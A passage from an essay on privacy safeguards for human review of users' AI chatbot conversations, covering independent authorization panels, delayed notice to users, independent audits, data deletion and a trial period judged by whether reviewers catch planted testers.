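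Requiring outside authorization would stop an AI company from deciding for itself whether reading a conversation is justified. Such checks already appear in *La Quadrature du Net* and in the proposals of Taipale and the European Parliament. Company staff could be required to get permission from an independent panel before opening an account. A panel could properly consider 50 requests a week, but if it received the 4,800 that ten reviewers could handle, it could only rubber-stamp them. When a threat was urgent, staff would need to be able to act first and have the panel review the decision afterwards. The panel's members would also need to know why a question about a particular pathogen was alarming, so some of their work would have to be secret. Parson foresaw this problem in 2007 and was deeply sceptical about whom to trust with such decisions.

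Telling people that someone has read their conversations would discourage careless reading, but immediately telling someone planning catastrophic misuse would warn him. Under *La Quadrature du Net*, authorities who single someone out for closer examination after an automated match must tell that person, but can wait until the notice no longer endangers their work. A company could follow the same rule, although an innocent user might find the notice more upsetting than never knowing.

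Audits can catch abuses that users never hear about. Anthropic's log of every access is a start, but the company itself keeps the log. De Mello Barreto proposes independent boards to check whether monitoring is expanding beyond its original purpose, and would let users sue if someone improperly opened or shared their data. He also wants companies to delete data after a fixed period unless a warrant requires them to keep it.

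A company might introduce human review for two years and renew it only if reviewers had found planted testers whom the software had missed, without investigating too many innocent users. The company and its critics would have to agree in advance on how many testers the reviewers must find and how hard the testers should try to avoid detection.
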